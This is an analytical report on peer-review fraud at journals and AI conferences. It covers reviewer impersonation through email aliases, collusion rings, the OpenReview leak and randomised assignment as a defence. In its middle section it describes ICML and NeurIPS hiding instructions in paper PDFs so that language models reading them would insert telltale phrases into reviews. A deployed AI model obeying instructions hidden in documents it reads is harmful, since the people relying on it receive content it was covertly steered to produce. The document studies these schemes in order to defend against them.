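AI has also made it easier to attach false papers to real people. *Fake Academic Journals Publish AI-Generated Papers Under Professors' Names* (LaChance, 2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report on a group of obscure journals that did this. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, came across them through a Google Scholar alert. When an editor uses published papers to check a reviewer, some of those papers may therefore be forgeries.

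The invitation that *PeerJ Computer Science* sent to Rachel So is still the closest documented case to an AI reviewing for a journal, but nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

### Checking a reviewer

Most of the early frauds would have failed if an editor had **found the reviewer's address independently** instead of using the one the author supplied. The safest source is the staff directory of the reviewer's university, reached through a search rather than a link in the author's letter. Bertram, who is also an editor, says he always checks the email address of a reviewer he chooses.

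Each lookup takes a few minutes. IOP Publishing averages 4.5 invitations per completed review, so a paper that needs two reviews takes nine invitations, and the lookups would take 45 minutes if each took five. An editor can cut this to ten or fifteen minutes by checking only the people who accept, before giving them the manuscript. The lookup doesn't catch anyone using a stolen university account, and it can't confirm the identity of a retired or independent scholar whom no directory lists.

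For those people, the editor can **compare the address with published papers**. If Lindqvist used the same Gmail address as the contact for a paper three years ago, it is probably his. This check takes minutes and protects honest reviewers who prefer a personal account. However, journals usually print an address only for the author who handles correspondence, so many junior researchers have never had theirs in print, and printed addresses go out of date when people change jobs. The editor should rely on papers in journals she knows, because someone who forges a paper in Lindqvist's name can put any address on it.

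The editor can also **write to the institution**, or to the reviewer at an address that the institution publishes, and ask whether this person agreed to review. SAGE did this in 2013, and one reply exposed the impersonation. Writing the email takes little effort, but the answer may take days and some universities won't discuss their staff, so it makes sense only when the first two checks disagree or find nothing. This check would expose someone impersonating Lindqvist, but it wouldn't catch the real Lindqvist doing a friend a favour, because he would confirm his own address.

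Once the reviews arrive, the editor can **check how long they took and how similar they are**. Some reviews in the SAGE case took only a few minutes, and investigators also compared the wording of different reviews. An editor who sees one paper at a time can't do this well, so the publisher needs software that compares reviews across papers and journals.

Speed is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems. Richardson and colleagues found 88 *PLOS ONE* editors with an unusual number of papers accepted within 30 days, but only seven authors whose papers went to those editors unusually often. *PLOS ONE* had once encouraged its editors to be quick. A fraudster who knows about the check can also wait two weeks before sending the review. Similar style is becoming weaker evidence too, because a language model can write ten reviews in ten styles, and two honest reviewers who polish their English with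 the same model may sound alike. I would treat a fast or familiar-sounding review as a reason to check the reviewer's address again, but never as proof of fraud.

The last check on a reviewer is to **look for ties to the author**. Robert Lindsay, an editor of *Osteoporosis International*, told Scientific American that authors had suggested relatives, members of their own department and students they supervised as reviewers. One woman suggested herself under her maiden name. Software can search for shared employers and joint papers in seconds if the publisher keeps good records. Eggleton (2025), in *Publishers need more help to combat malicious academic networks*, calls IOP Publishing's single database of all its editorial contacts "priceless" because staff can immediately see whether a reviewer for one journal is an author at another.

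Searching for past co-authorship produces false positives. In a small field, nearly everyone has written with everyone else, and a physicist may have hundreds of co-authors she has never met. A journal can reduce false positives by counting only recent papers with few authors. The search still misses ties that don't appear in publication records, such as friendship, payment or use of the same paper mill.

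Journals should run the same search on their own editors. Ross (2026), in *Who is to blame for a journal’s recent glut of retractions?*, asks whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can be expected to keep track of conflicts, or whether publishers need better systems. Publishers need better systems for editors' own conflicts, since an editor who wants to help a friend won't report himself.

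### Checking guest editors and authors

A guest editor can admit dozens of papers, so a journal can justify spending much more time checking a guest editor. An hour checking the nanotechnology proposers would have come to 45 seconds for each of the 80 manuscripts. Calling each proposer through the university's switchboard would have exposed the impostors. The journal could also ask the head of department to confirm the proposal in writing.

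None of this stops a real scientist who intends to sell places in the issue, so the journal also has to limit what a guest editor can do alone. A permanent editor can approve the reviewers for the first few papers and make the final decision on every paper, although guest editors then save the journal less work. If submissions suddenly surge or papers don't fit the theme, the journal should investigate before accepting more.

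*Applied Nanoscience* has tightened its rules in a similar way. In its *Special Issue Policies*, the journal promises in-depth checks on everyone who proposes an issue, and it now accepts fewer proposals. It loses some good issues as a result, but its editors have fewer to supervise.

Authors need lighter checks. The most useful one is to email every co-author at submission, preferably at an address the submitting author didn't supply, and ask them to confirm their part in the paper. Software can send the emails, but staff must follow up with anyone who doesn't answer. This check exposes anyone who lists a well-known researcher without permission, but not someone who paid to be listed as an author, because that person will willingly confirm.

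Journals should also watch for changes after submission. Retraction Watch's *Technology journal pulls papers for unauthorized author changes, fictitious emails* (2026) describes six papers whose author lists changed during revision without the editors' approval. The authors had given fictitious email addresses when they submitted and replaced them after acceptance. A paper mill that sells places on an accepted paper has to add its customers late, so editors should ask for an explanation when a name is added at that stage. The reason may be innocent, such as a colleague having run an extra experiment a reviewer requested.

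### Investigating a fake and correcting the record

Fake reviewers have usually reviewed more than one paper, so SAGE's investigators listed every paper that the suspicious accounts had supposedly written or reviewed. They found more accounts by comparing the reviews, the reference lists and the reviewers whom authors had nominated. They contacted the authors only after researching the case thoroughly, and they brought in Chen's university when his answers were unsatisfactory.

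This took 14 months and about 20 people, which a small society journal could not manage without its publisher. Readers keep using the papers in the meantime, so a journal can warn them with an expression of concern, a notice that a paper is under investigation.

Even a long investigation can miss a lot. Springer said its work in 2015 had not revealed the extent of the fraud at *Tumor Biology*. Fabian Wittmers, a postdoctoral researcher, had reported 352 suspect articles in the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*. Only one of them was among the 120 that Elsevier retracted for manipulated review, and the journal had retracted 11 others for different reasons. Wittmers and Elsevier may have been looking for different problems, but their lists overlap so little that neither is likely to be complete.

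The journal then has to decide what to do with the papers. A fake review means that fewer independent people vouched for the research than the editor thought, or none at all, but it doesn't show that the research is wrong. The *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* sent published articles that fitted its scope for a new review. In 2012 *Optics & Laser Technology* retracted 11 papers after an intruder used an editor's account to assign them to fake reviewers, and it invited the authors, who were not implicated, to resubmit. SAGE, by contrast, refused to reinstate any of its 60 papers, even for authors who might have known nothing about the ring.

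Malafaia argues that retraction was too harsh. Reviewers chosen by the editors had also assessed the papers, and he says his analysis of the reviews shows that the false reviews did not help him. Elsevier replied that it was accusing him only of supplying false addresses, and that it had to retract the papers because it could no longer trust the process. More than 50 co-authors also lost papers. An official at the University of São Paulo pointed out that suggesting reviewers is the job of the corresponding author, who need not consult the others.

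Retraction is still the better default, because a dishonest author would risk almost nothing by faking a review if the worst outcome were a second, honest one. But the journal should offer a fresh review to co-authors who had no part in choosing the reviewers, and it should state in the retraction notice whether the problem lies in the review, the data or both. Otherwise readers will suspect every author of misconduct.

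The publisher should also tell the people whose names the fraudster used, and warn other publishers. Frontiers offered to share its methods and findings for this reason. In early 2025 Eggleton wrote that the industry's ethics bodies had given little guidance on handling organised networks, and that she often saw authors with records of misconduct continue to publish, win funding and be promoted.

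### Whether to stop accepting suggested reviewers

Some editors would stop letting authors suggest reviewers. John Loadsman, an editor of an anaesthesia journal that doesn't allow suggestions, called the practice "completely nuts". In 2015 BioMed Central removed the form in which authors entered reviewers' names. It said editors could still invite suggestions in the cover letter, with a university address or other information that would help to verify the suggested reviewer (infoDOCKET, 2015).

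The argument against a ban is that editors need the reviewers authors suggest. After a journal retracted 26 papers over fake reviews, an Elsevier spokesperson quoted by Retraction Watch (2017) said that editors had to weigh the risk of using suggested reviewers against the difficulty of finding willing experts. Finding them has since become harder, as invitations go unanswered more often. Lindsay said that Western editors often know none of the people whom authors from Asia suggest. Without suggestions, those editors would probably rely even more on the reviewers they already know.

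A ban also wouldn't stop the newer frauds. Corrupt guest editors choose the reviewers themselves, and the editors at *Science of the Total Environment* who handled their own collaborators' papers didn't need a false address.

In 2017 Elsevier advised editors to accept authors' suggestions for reviewers but always add reviewers the author had not suggested. This would have given most of the papers in the SAGE case at least one independent reviewer. A fake review can still do harm when a paper also has independent reviewers. Malafaia's papers had both, and Elsevier retracted all 45.

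A simpler change would be for journals to keep asking authors for the names of suggested reviewers but stop asking for their email addresses, because an author who supplies an address he controls can write the review himself. The names would still help a busy editor, who would have to spend a few minutes finding each address, as she should anyway. An author could still suggest a friend, so the journal would have to check for ties and treat the suggested reviewer's report as an addition to the two or three it requires.

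## Conferences: confirming who the reviewers are

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and decide on all of them by a fixed date. A journal editor looks for two or three reviewers at a time, while a large AI conference needs thousands at once. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reported in its retrospective that its 2026 meeting received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. Spending five minutes looking up each reviewer's address, as a journal editor might, would take staff about 1,500 hours.

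Conferences also have to recruit many new reviewers. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that the review committee for AAAI, another large AI conference, tripled in a year to 28,000 members, so at least two thirds of them had not served the year before. The need for reviewers is still growing. ICLR's 2027 meeting drew about 60,000 submissions, according to a post by the researcher Hiemstra (2026).

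Many conferences let reviewers volunteer online. On its 2026 form, ICLR asked for a web page, an OpenReview profile, a Google Scholar profile, a current position, an affiliation and an email address. An impostor could copy most of this from a real researcher's website and supply only his own email address. Organizers have little time to check these details. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, let reviewers register until 24 hours after the 2026 paper deadline and planned to check their qualifications the next day.

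### The 94 false profiles

OpenReview is the nonprofit platform on which most leading AI conferences run their reviewing. Its staff investigated several conferences in early 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities, some of them belonging to meta-reviewers, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, describe what the impostors were after, which was to review their own papers:

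1. A dishonest author signs up as a reviewer under another researcher's name, with that researcher's affiliation and publications but an email address the author controls.
2. The organisers check the publication record and find it good enough, because it belongs to a real expert.
3. The impostor tries to get his own paper to review, either by "bidding" for it (telling the conference which papers he would like) or by making his false profile look like a close match.
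4. If he succeeds, he recommends his paper for acceptance.

Some impostors ran several profiles to improve their chances. Others worked with a second dishonest researcher and traded favourable reviews.

Nihar Shah, who sits on OpenReview's board, says the platform blocked all 94 before they could do any real damage, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review*. He estimates that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake, which would have meant about 90 reviewers at ICLR 2026. He bases the estimate on experience, not a random sample, and 94 is only the number that staff found. One in 200 is also the rate in the earlier example of a journal with 20,000 accounts, where about four out of five flagged accounts were honest. A conference that automatically expelled everyone its checks flagged could easily expel mostly honest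 reviewers.

### What a university address proves

All 94 profiles had confirmed email addresses. Of these, 92 were at reputable universities, and the other two used the ".edu" domains of institutions that no longer exist.

In many cases the impostor had used an alias, an extra address that delivers mail to an existing inbox. Many universities let members and visitors create their own aliases. A visitor at Tomas Lindqvist's university could create one that looks like Lindqvist's name and receive OpenReview's confirmation link in the visitor's own inbox. The alias would also pass a check that the address matches Lindqvist's employer, because it uses the university's domain.

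A confirmed university address therefore proves only that its user has access to the university's email system, not that the university gave the address to the person it appears to name. The university may be able to trace who created an alias, but only if somebody asks and the university agrees to investigate.

OpenReview still relies on institutional email addresses. According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, a new user with an address at a listed institution can activate a profile immediately, while a user with a free address may wait up to two weeks for a moderator. *Expediting Profile Activation* states that people without an institutional address can speed up activation with a complete profile and a homepage that shows their email address and career details. Immediate activation is therefore open to anyone with the kind of address that 92 of the 94 impostors had.

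A practical reason for this is that every author also needs a profile, and ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors. But a false reviewer can do more harm than a false co-author, so a conference could accept the quick check for authors and ask for more from reviewers before sending them papers.

Many conferences import their reviewer lists from previous years, so an impostor who gets through once undetected may keep receiving invitations. ICLR's form also asked volunteers whether they had reviewed for ICLR or two similar conferences in the past five years, and an impostor who had done so could truthfully answer yes. Conferences should recheck imported reviewers whose identity was never confirmed by anything stronger than an email address.

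An invented scholar in China had a similar record in 2026. ScienceNet's *“学术假人”现形记* (2026) reports that "Chen Haoyao", supposedly a lecturer at Zhengzhou University, appeared in the programmes or participant lists of at least six academic conferences between June and October, on subjects from music history to materials science. Two of the conferences took place on the same days. The university said it employed nobody of that name. One organiser had planned to check identity documents at the registration desk, but Chen never arrived, so the name stayed in the programme. A conference would make the same mistake with reviewers if it checked their identities after sending them papers.

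### What would have stopped the impostors

Shah and colleagues write that OpenReview already applies several of their recommendations, but they do not say which. The table compares the recommendations with the checks that OpenReview and its conferences describe publicly in 2026. OpenReview may well run other checks that it does not disclose.

| Recommendation | Whom it would have caught | OpenReview in 2026 |
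|---|---|---|
| Tie reviewers to past papers through the same account or email address | Impostors claiming papers that someone else submitted | Profiles list papers, but users can add these themselves |
| Match an ORCID login to the iD on past papers | Impostors who can't log in as the real author | Users can link an iD, but don't need one to sign up |
| Require vouching, with consequences for the voucher | Impostors without an established accomplice | Not part of the published sign-up steps |
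| Examine profiles created just before a deadline | Impostors who sign up late | Published moderation rules depend on the email domain, not the date |
| Remove duplicate profiles | People who reuse details across profiles | Blocks some duplicated details, including links |
| Let the public see profiles | Impostors whom the victim or a colleague notices | Career histories are public |
| Compare network addresses and browsers | One person using two profiles on one computer | Not disclosed |
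| Have universities monitor aliases | Impostors who create an alias in someone else's name | Depends on each university |

Linking a reviewer to the account that submitted their past papers is probably the best of these checks. An impostor can copy a researcher's list of publications but can't log in to that account. The check works less well for people whose earlier papers went through other systems, or whose old university has closed their email account.

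ORCID could fill some of that gap. In February 2026 the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing, asked authors to create an ORCID iD and link it to their OpenReview profile so that it could match papers to the right authors when names are ambiguous (Post, 2026, *New ORCID iD based author representation*). If published papers carry an iD, a conference can also ask a reviewer to log in with the same one.

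OpenReview blocks duplicate links, which protects people who already have a profile. Once Lindqvist has listed his Google Scholar page, nobody else can add it. But if he has never used OpenReview, an impostor can add the page first, and Lindqvist may discover the fraud only when he tries to add the link himself and can't.

Checking new profiles closely takes little effort, but many honest newcomers also sign up shortly before a deadline because they need a profile to submit. A more selective test would flag only new profiles that claim a long publication record and volunteer to review. An impostor could avoid it by signing up months early.

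Universities could stop the fraud at its source by flagging new email aliases that resemble another person's name. People who share a name or have changed theirs would cause some false alarms, and thousands of universities would have to adopt the check to close the gap everywhere. A conference could act sooner by asking reviewers to log in through their university, if the university passes on the account holder's name. An alias wouldn't change that name.

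### Real reviewers who let a model judge

A reviewer can pass all of these checks, paste the paper into a language model and submit its output. The review then carries the name of a real, qualified person who didn't make the judgement in it. If two reviewers of the same paper do this with the same model, the conference may be counting one opinion twice.

The objection holds even if the model is a good reviewer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a conference that wants such reviews can commission and label them itself, as AAAI did for 22,977 papers at its 2026 meeting, so it gains nothing from receiving them disguised as independent human opinions.

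ICML 2026 tried two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The strict policy banned it. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one policy or the other, and a later anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

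The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. This suggests that a total ban changes results little on average. The experiment doesn't show that handing over the whole judgement is harmless, because it compared policies, and some reviewers broke the rules under both.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML also set a trap for reviewers under the strict policy. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model that read the file to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person wouldn't see the instruction and would be very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001,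 and a human checked every flagged review.

The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers without further review. Each submission names one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 held this role for the 497 rejected papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

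Such a trap produces very few false positives but misses many offenders. The organisers say it is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless, who feed in the PDF and copy out the answer.

Hidden instructions can also mislead honest reviewers. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, put similar ones in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it to win a good review. He also objected that a trap "presumes bad faith". Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that researchers at ICML had overwhelmingly supported it. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but it could not warn everyone in advance without revealing the trap.

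ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, so finding poor reviews mattered more than finding banned AI use. It ran two AI-text detectors on every review. When both classified a review as entirely machine-written, ICLR told the area chair (the senior researcher overseeing that paper), who considered this when judging the review's quality. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if chairs repeatedly flag their work as poor.

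Detector results need human follow-up. At a conference of ICLR's size, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews would flag more than 700 of them. Requiring two detectors to agree helps less than it seems to, because both may misclassify the same kind of text, such as a human-written review polished by a model. ICLR's approach suits that uncertainty because a wrong flag only takes up some of a chair's time. ICML needed much stronger evidence because it was rejecting papers.

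### Making authors supply the reviewers

Reciprocal reviewing helps conferences recruit enough reviewers and gives them some leverage over those they recruit. A reciprocal reviewer has a paper under consideration, while an impostor who volunteers through an online form has little to lose under the false name. Reciprocal reviewing therefore raises L, the loss on being caught, in the earlier formula for when a false identity is worthwhile.

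For 2027, ICLR's guidelines require anyone with three or more papers to review at least six, and every submission to have a registered reviewer among its authors if any of them qualifies. To qualify, an author needs one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. ICLR takes this information from OpenReview profiles and may reject papers whose authors' profiles are inaccurate. A dishonest author could still list an impersonated expert as a co-author and nominate that "expert" to review, but ICLR publishes all authors' names after its decisions, so the real expert could notice.

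This system's weakness is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. When ICML rejected the 497 papers, it also rejected the work of the offenders' co-authors. ICML's rules for other abuses, such as collusion or submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, go further. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the organisers can reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, including a group leader who didn't know about the abuse. Suppose a professor has twelve papers, each with three different students. If one student cheats, the other 35 could lose their papers.

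The organisers argue that this makes group leaders more vigilant, and it probably does. A professor can ask twelve groups of students whether they have followed the rules, but a first-year student can't supervise the professor, or students on eleven papers she has never seen. Rejecting a paper whose authors nominated a dishonest reviewer is easier to defend, because they chose that person and benefit from the reviewing system. Rejecting unrelated papers makes sense only if their authors took part in the fraud.

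Both kinds of penalty also depend on knowing who the offender is. If someone posing as Lindqvist cheats, the conference could reject the real Lindqvist's papers. Organisers should contact the reviewer at an address they found independently before they punish anyone.

### The leak of November 2025

A platform that stores reviewers' identities can also leak them. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who are supposed to be anonymous during review. OpenReview fixed the flaw within about an hour, but somebody had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers (45% of the conference, according to ICLR) and circulated them online. By the next morning, someone had named the reviewers in comments on 600 papers.

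Authors and reviewers began trying to collude, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also heard that people might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, so it could no longer trust changes reviewers had made during the discussion. It froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their state before it, and gave every paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. Starting again with new reviewers would have been safer, but ICLR judged that it would take too much of the community's time.

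This removed the scores most likely to reflect pressure, along with any that reviewers had changed for good reasons. The new chairs had to work out how each discussion would probably have ended. ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years. This is reassuring about the conference overall, but it doesn't show whether each paper got a fair decision.

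The flaw affected other conferences less. At ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for language research, it exposed the chairs of nine papers, according to OpenReview's server logs. ACL Rolling Review replaced those chairs as a precaution (*Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage*, 2025). HotCRP, another review system, also had a vulnerability in its programming interface, which Kohler (2026) disclosed.

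Stronger identity checks would not have prevented any of this, and could have made it worse, because a briber can use a confirmed name and address to contact a reviewer. A conference has to record who reviewed what, but it can avoid storing much else. NeurIPS (2026) already asks people to declare family and close personal relationships in their OpenReview profiles to avoid conflicts of interest. If a platform added passport scans, one flaw could expose those too, which is a good reason to leave document checks to an outside company.

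### Automated submissions

Conferences also have to consider authors who submit papers without wanting them accepted. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that someone could use AI to flood a conference with worthless papers in order to help a few genuine ones. The idea depends on conferences accepting a fairly constant share of submissions. If a conference accepts a share α and reviewers reject all the worthless papers, the acceptance rate for genuine papers becomes

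α × (1 + worthless papers ÷ genuine papers)

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 25% of them, or 2,500. If it also receives 2,000 worthless papers, rejects them all, and still accepts 25% of the total, it will accept 3,000 of the genuine papers, or 30%.

Shan and colleagues had software submit a single paper, which they promptly removed, and so showed that it could carry out the steps. They present the flood as a potential threat, not something that has happened. A flood would also be an inefficient way to cheat. In the example, an author with ten genuine papers would gain half an acceptance on average, and other people would get the other 499.5. Only somebody with many papers at the same conference, such as a paper mill, would gain much.

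The plan would harm reviewing even if it failed, because volunteers would have to read 2,000 more papers. Rejecting the papers early would not remove the pressure on acceptance rates, because ICLR calculates its published rate (27.4% for 2026) from all valid submissions, including those it rejected without a decision from reviewers and those that authors withdrew.

The most direct defence is to decide roughly how many papers to accept before seeing how many arrive. Extra submissions would then not improve the genuine ones' chances of acceptance, although the conference might have to reject good work in a strong year. Shan and colleagues also discuss submission fees, which IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced for 2026. A fee makes it expensive to submit many papers but is hardest on researchers with little funding.

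For 2027, ICLR limits each person to 20 papers and lets authors submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. According to ICLR's account of the policy, about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and these were accepted at about half the rate of the others. Like arXiv's monthly cap, the limits work only if each person has one profile. *OpenReview Documentation* says that submissions must come from human authors, but a person who can create university email aliases could open a new profile for each extra paper.

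Newcomers can also get around the one-paper limit by listing a qualified researcher who did none of the work as a co-author. ICLR acknowledges that the rule gives such researchers a reason to sell or trade their names. It asks people to report anyone who does this, since they would pass any identity check.

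## Conferences: limiting collusion among reviewers

Reviewers who pass every identity check can still agree to praise each other's papers. The agreement works only if the conference assigns them those papers, so much of the work on preventing collusion concerns paper assignment.

### How papers reach reviewers

In its first round of reviewing, AAAI's 2026 conference had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. Software does this by giving every pairing of a reviewer and a paper a score, based on how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's own publications and how eagerly the reviewer has bid to review it. The software then searches for the assignment with the highest total score. Each paper must get enough reviewers, nobody may get too many papers, and nobody may review a paper for which they have declared a conflict of interest.

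Bids strongly influence which papers reviewers receive. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, explain that AAAI raised a text score between 0 and 1 to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.5 therefore got 0.84, ahead of a better-qualified reviewer who had 0.8 and did not bid. An unwilling reviewer with the same 0.5 got about one millionth. More than half of the reviewers who bid positively on any paper received only papers they had bid on.

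Bidding helps honest reviewers get papers they want to read, but it also lets dishonest ones choose whom they review. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated one dishonest bidder using data from ICLR 2018, which had 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never received it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding for that paper and against all the others. The same strategy gave the hundredth-best match more than a one in four chance of getting the paper.

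### How a collusion ring works

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring that the organisers of an unnamed AI conference had uncovered. Reviewers are supposed to judge papers without knowing who wrote them, but the ring's members told one another the titles of their papers. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review the papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews. Members sometimes sent threatening emails to other reviewers, and some changed their names on the reviewing platform during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

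One friendly review can change the outcome because decisions on many papers are close to chance. Littman cites a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same tenth of its submissions. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Conferences also limit how many papers they accept, so a paper that gets in through a collusion ring usually takes the place of another.

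Three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of collusion rings, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*. Many more scholars contacted Littman to describe similar behaviour after his article appeared.

Collusion rings used to form among colleagues who already trusted one another. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found reviewers recruiting strangers through public posts on social platforms. The posts name a conference and usually a subject, and offer to trade bids and high scores. These partners have never worked together, so a search for shared papers or employers won't connect them. AAAI (2026) told its community in August that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of people coordinating bids for its 2027 conference.

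### Blocking reciprocal pairs

For that conference, AAAI is programming its software never to let two people review each other's papers if each has bid on the other's. The software will also avoid such pairs where it can when the bids aren't mutual. Some pairs will remain, for instance when an emergency reviewer joins late, and the organisers will check those pairs' reviews for scores that the text doesn't support.

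This defence barely lowers the total match score. AAAI's previous method would have produced 950 pairs with mutual bids in the first round of the 2026 conference, and the new one produced none. When Cui and colleagues switched off only the penalty for such pairs in a separate test, 197 of them returned and the score rose by just 0.1%.

A rule against two people reviewing each other's papers is easy to evade. Three people can arrange for A to review B's paper, B to review C's and C to review A's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) also studies assignments that exclude these longer loops, but according to Xing and Brian, excluding them becomes harder as the loops get longer.

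Even two people can get round the ban. If A is assigned B's paper but B isn't assigned A's, the ban doesn't apply, and B can give A's paper a favourable review at the next conference. In Xing and Brian's simulations, the ban reduced the share of colluding bids that succeeded from 31% to 26% for pairs, but hardly reduced it for larger rings.

### Randomised assignment

Jecmen and colleagues propose making the assignment partly a lottery, so that no bid can guarantee a paper. Their program chooses a probability x for every pairing of a reviewer and a paper. It makes the expected total match score,

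sum of (match score × x) over all pairings,

as large as possible within three limits:

- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can review.
- No probability exceeds a cap, q, which the organisers choose.

The software then draws an assignment from these probabilities. It has to decide pairings together, because a separate coin toss for each would leave some papers with too many reviewers and others with none. It finds a loop of undecided pairings, then raises some of their probabilities and lowers others until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses the direction at random so that every pairing keeps its original probability overall, and it repeats this until every pairing is settled. For example, if two reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting each of two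 papers, a single coin toss can decide who gets which.

Suppose a paper needs three reviewers and the cap q is 0.5. The reviewers' probabilities of getting the paper must add up to 3, so at least six reviewers must be eligible for the draw. If workload limits don't interfere, the program gives the six best matches a probability of 0.5 each, and the draw picks three of them. A colluder whose bid puts him in the top six gets the paper half the time. Without the cap, he would be certain to get it if he reached the top three.

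Suppose the colluder has four duplicate accounts among the six. Each has a 0.5 probability of being selected, so he gets two of the three places on average. He is certain to get at least one, because only two honest reviewers are in the draw. With all six accounts, he would take all three places.

Like arXiv's monthly limit, the cap works only if each person has one account. Some of the impostors behind the 94 false profiles that Shah and colleagues found on OpenReview had several accounts.

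Four friends who collude can influence a paper's reviews as much as one person with four accounts. To limit this, organisers can group reviewers, for example by university, and never assign two people from the same group to the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the best assignment under this rule. When they put reviewers into random groups of 15, the rule did not reduce the quality of matches between reviewers and papers. The rule would limit a person with four accounts to one reviewer slot per paper if all four claimed the same university, but not if that person had borrowed names from four different ones.

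Some reviewers bid on a paper because they want to reject it, and the cap halves their chance of being assigned it too. But it can't make reviewers honest once they have the paper.

### What the cap costs and where it is used

In the ICLR 2018 data, a cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. The loss is noticeable because some papers go to less suitable reviewers, but the cap provides a guarantee that holds no matter how someone bids.

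A cap on its own can also leave useful randomness unused. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three papers and three equally suitable reviewers, where each paper needs one review. With q at 0.5, giving each reviewer a one in three chance of every paper scores the same in the program as giving each a one in two chance of two papers. Standard software tends to pick the second, which helps a colluder without improving the assignment.

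Their solution is to make each extra bit of probability worth slightly less than the one before. One version replaces x in the total with x − 0.1x². If all the match scores are 1, three reviewers with a one-third chance each add 0.967 per paper, while two with a one-half chance each add 0.95, so the program spreads the chances across three reviewers. The colluder's probability falls from a half to a third, and the reviewers are just as suitable.

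Several AAAI conferences have used the simple cap, and OpenReview includes it in its software, according to Xu and colleagues. NeurIPS used the spreading formula in 2024 and 2025. AAAI's 2025 conference used neither, but its 2026 conference combined the formula with penalties for reciprocal pairs and for assigning past co-authors to the same paper. It also rewarded giving a paper reviewers from different parts of the world. In the first round, there were 158 co-author pairs reviewing the same paper, compared with 1,028 under the old method.

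AAAI kept 97.2% of the best possible match score in that round, compared with 90.8% at ICLR, but its protection against collusion may be weaker. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026), by the researchers who designed AAAI's method, tested it with a cap of 0.9, which could let a lone colluder succeed nine times in ten. On a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, a simple cap at that level lowered the match score by only 0.1% but left the number of reciprocal pairs unchanged at 86. A conference's use of randomised assignment is therefore little evidence of protection unless the conference also gives the value of q.

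Nobody has measured how much a cap reduces collusion at a real conference. Jecmen and colleagues point out that measuring this would require knowing who was colluding.

### Why strangers keep their side of the deal

Randomised assignment may have a second benefit, which Xing and Brian found by asking why strangers who trade bids don't cheat each other. When two strangers have each been assigned the other's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks punishment. It doesn't help the reviewer's own paper, because the other reviewer decides separately what to write. Each is therefore better off reviewing honestly, whatever the other does. If both foresee this, neither has a reason to trade bids, and nobody has a reason to advertise for partners.

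People do advertise, so something must make them keep their promises. Xing and Brian suggest that it is the prospect of future deals. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and a recruitment group can remember who failed to deliver. In their model, a partnership can last if

w ≥ (e + s) ÷ b + c ÷ (a × b)

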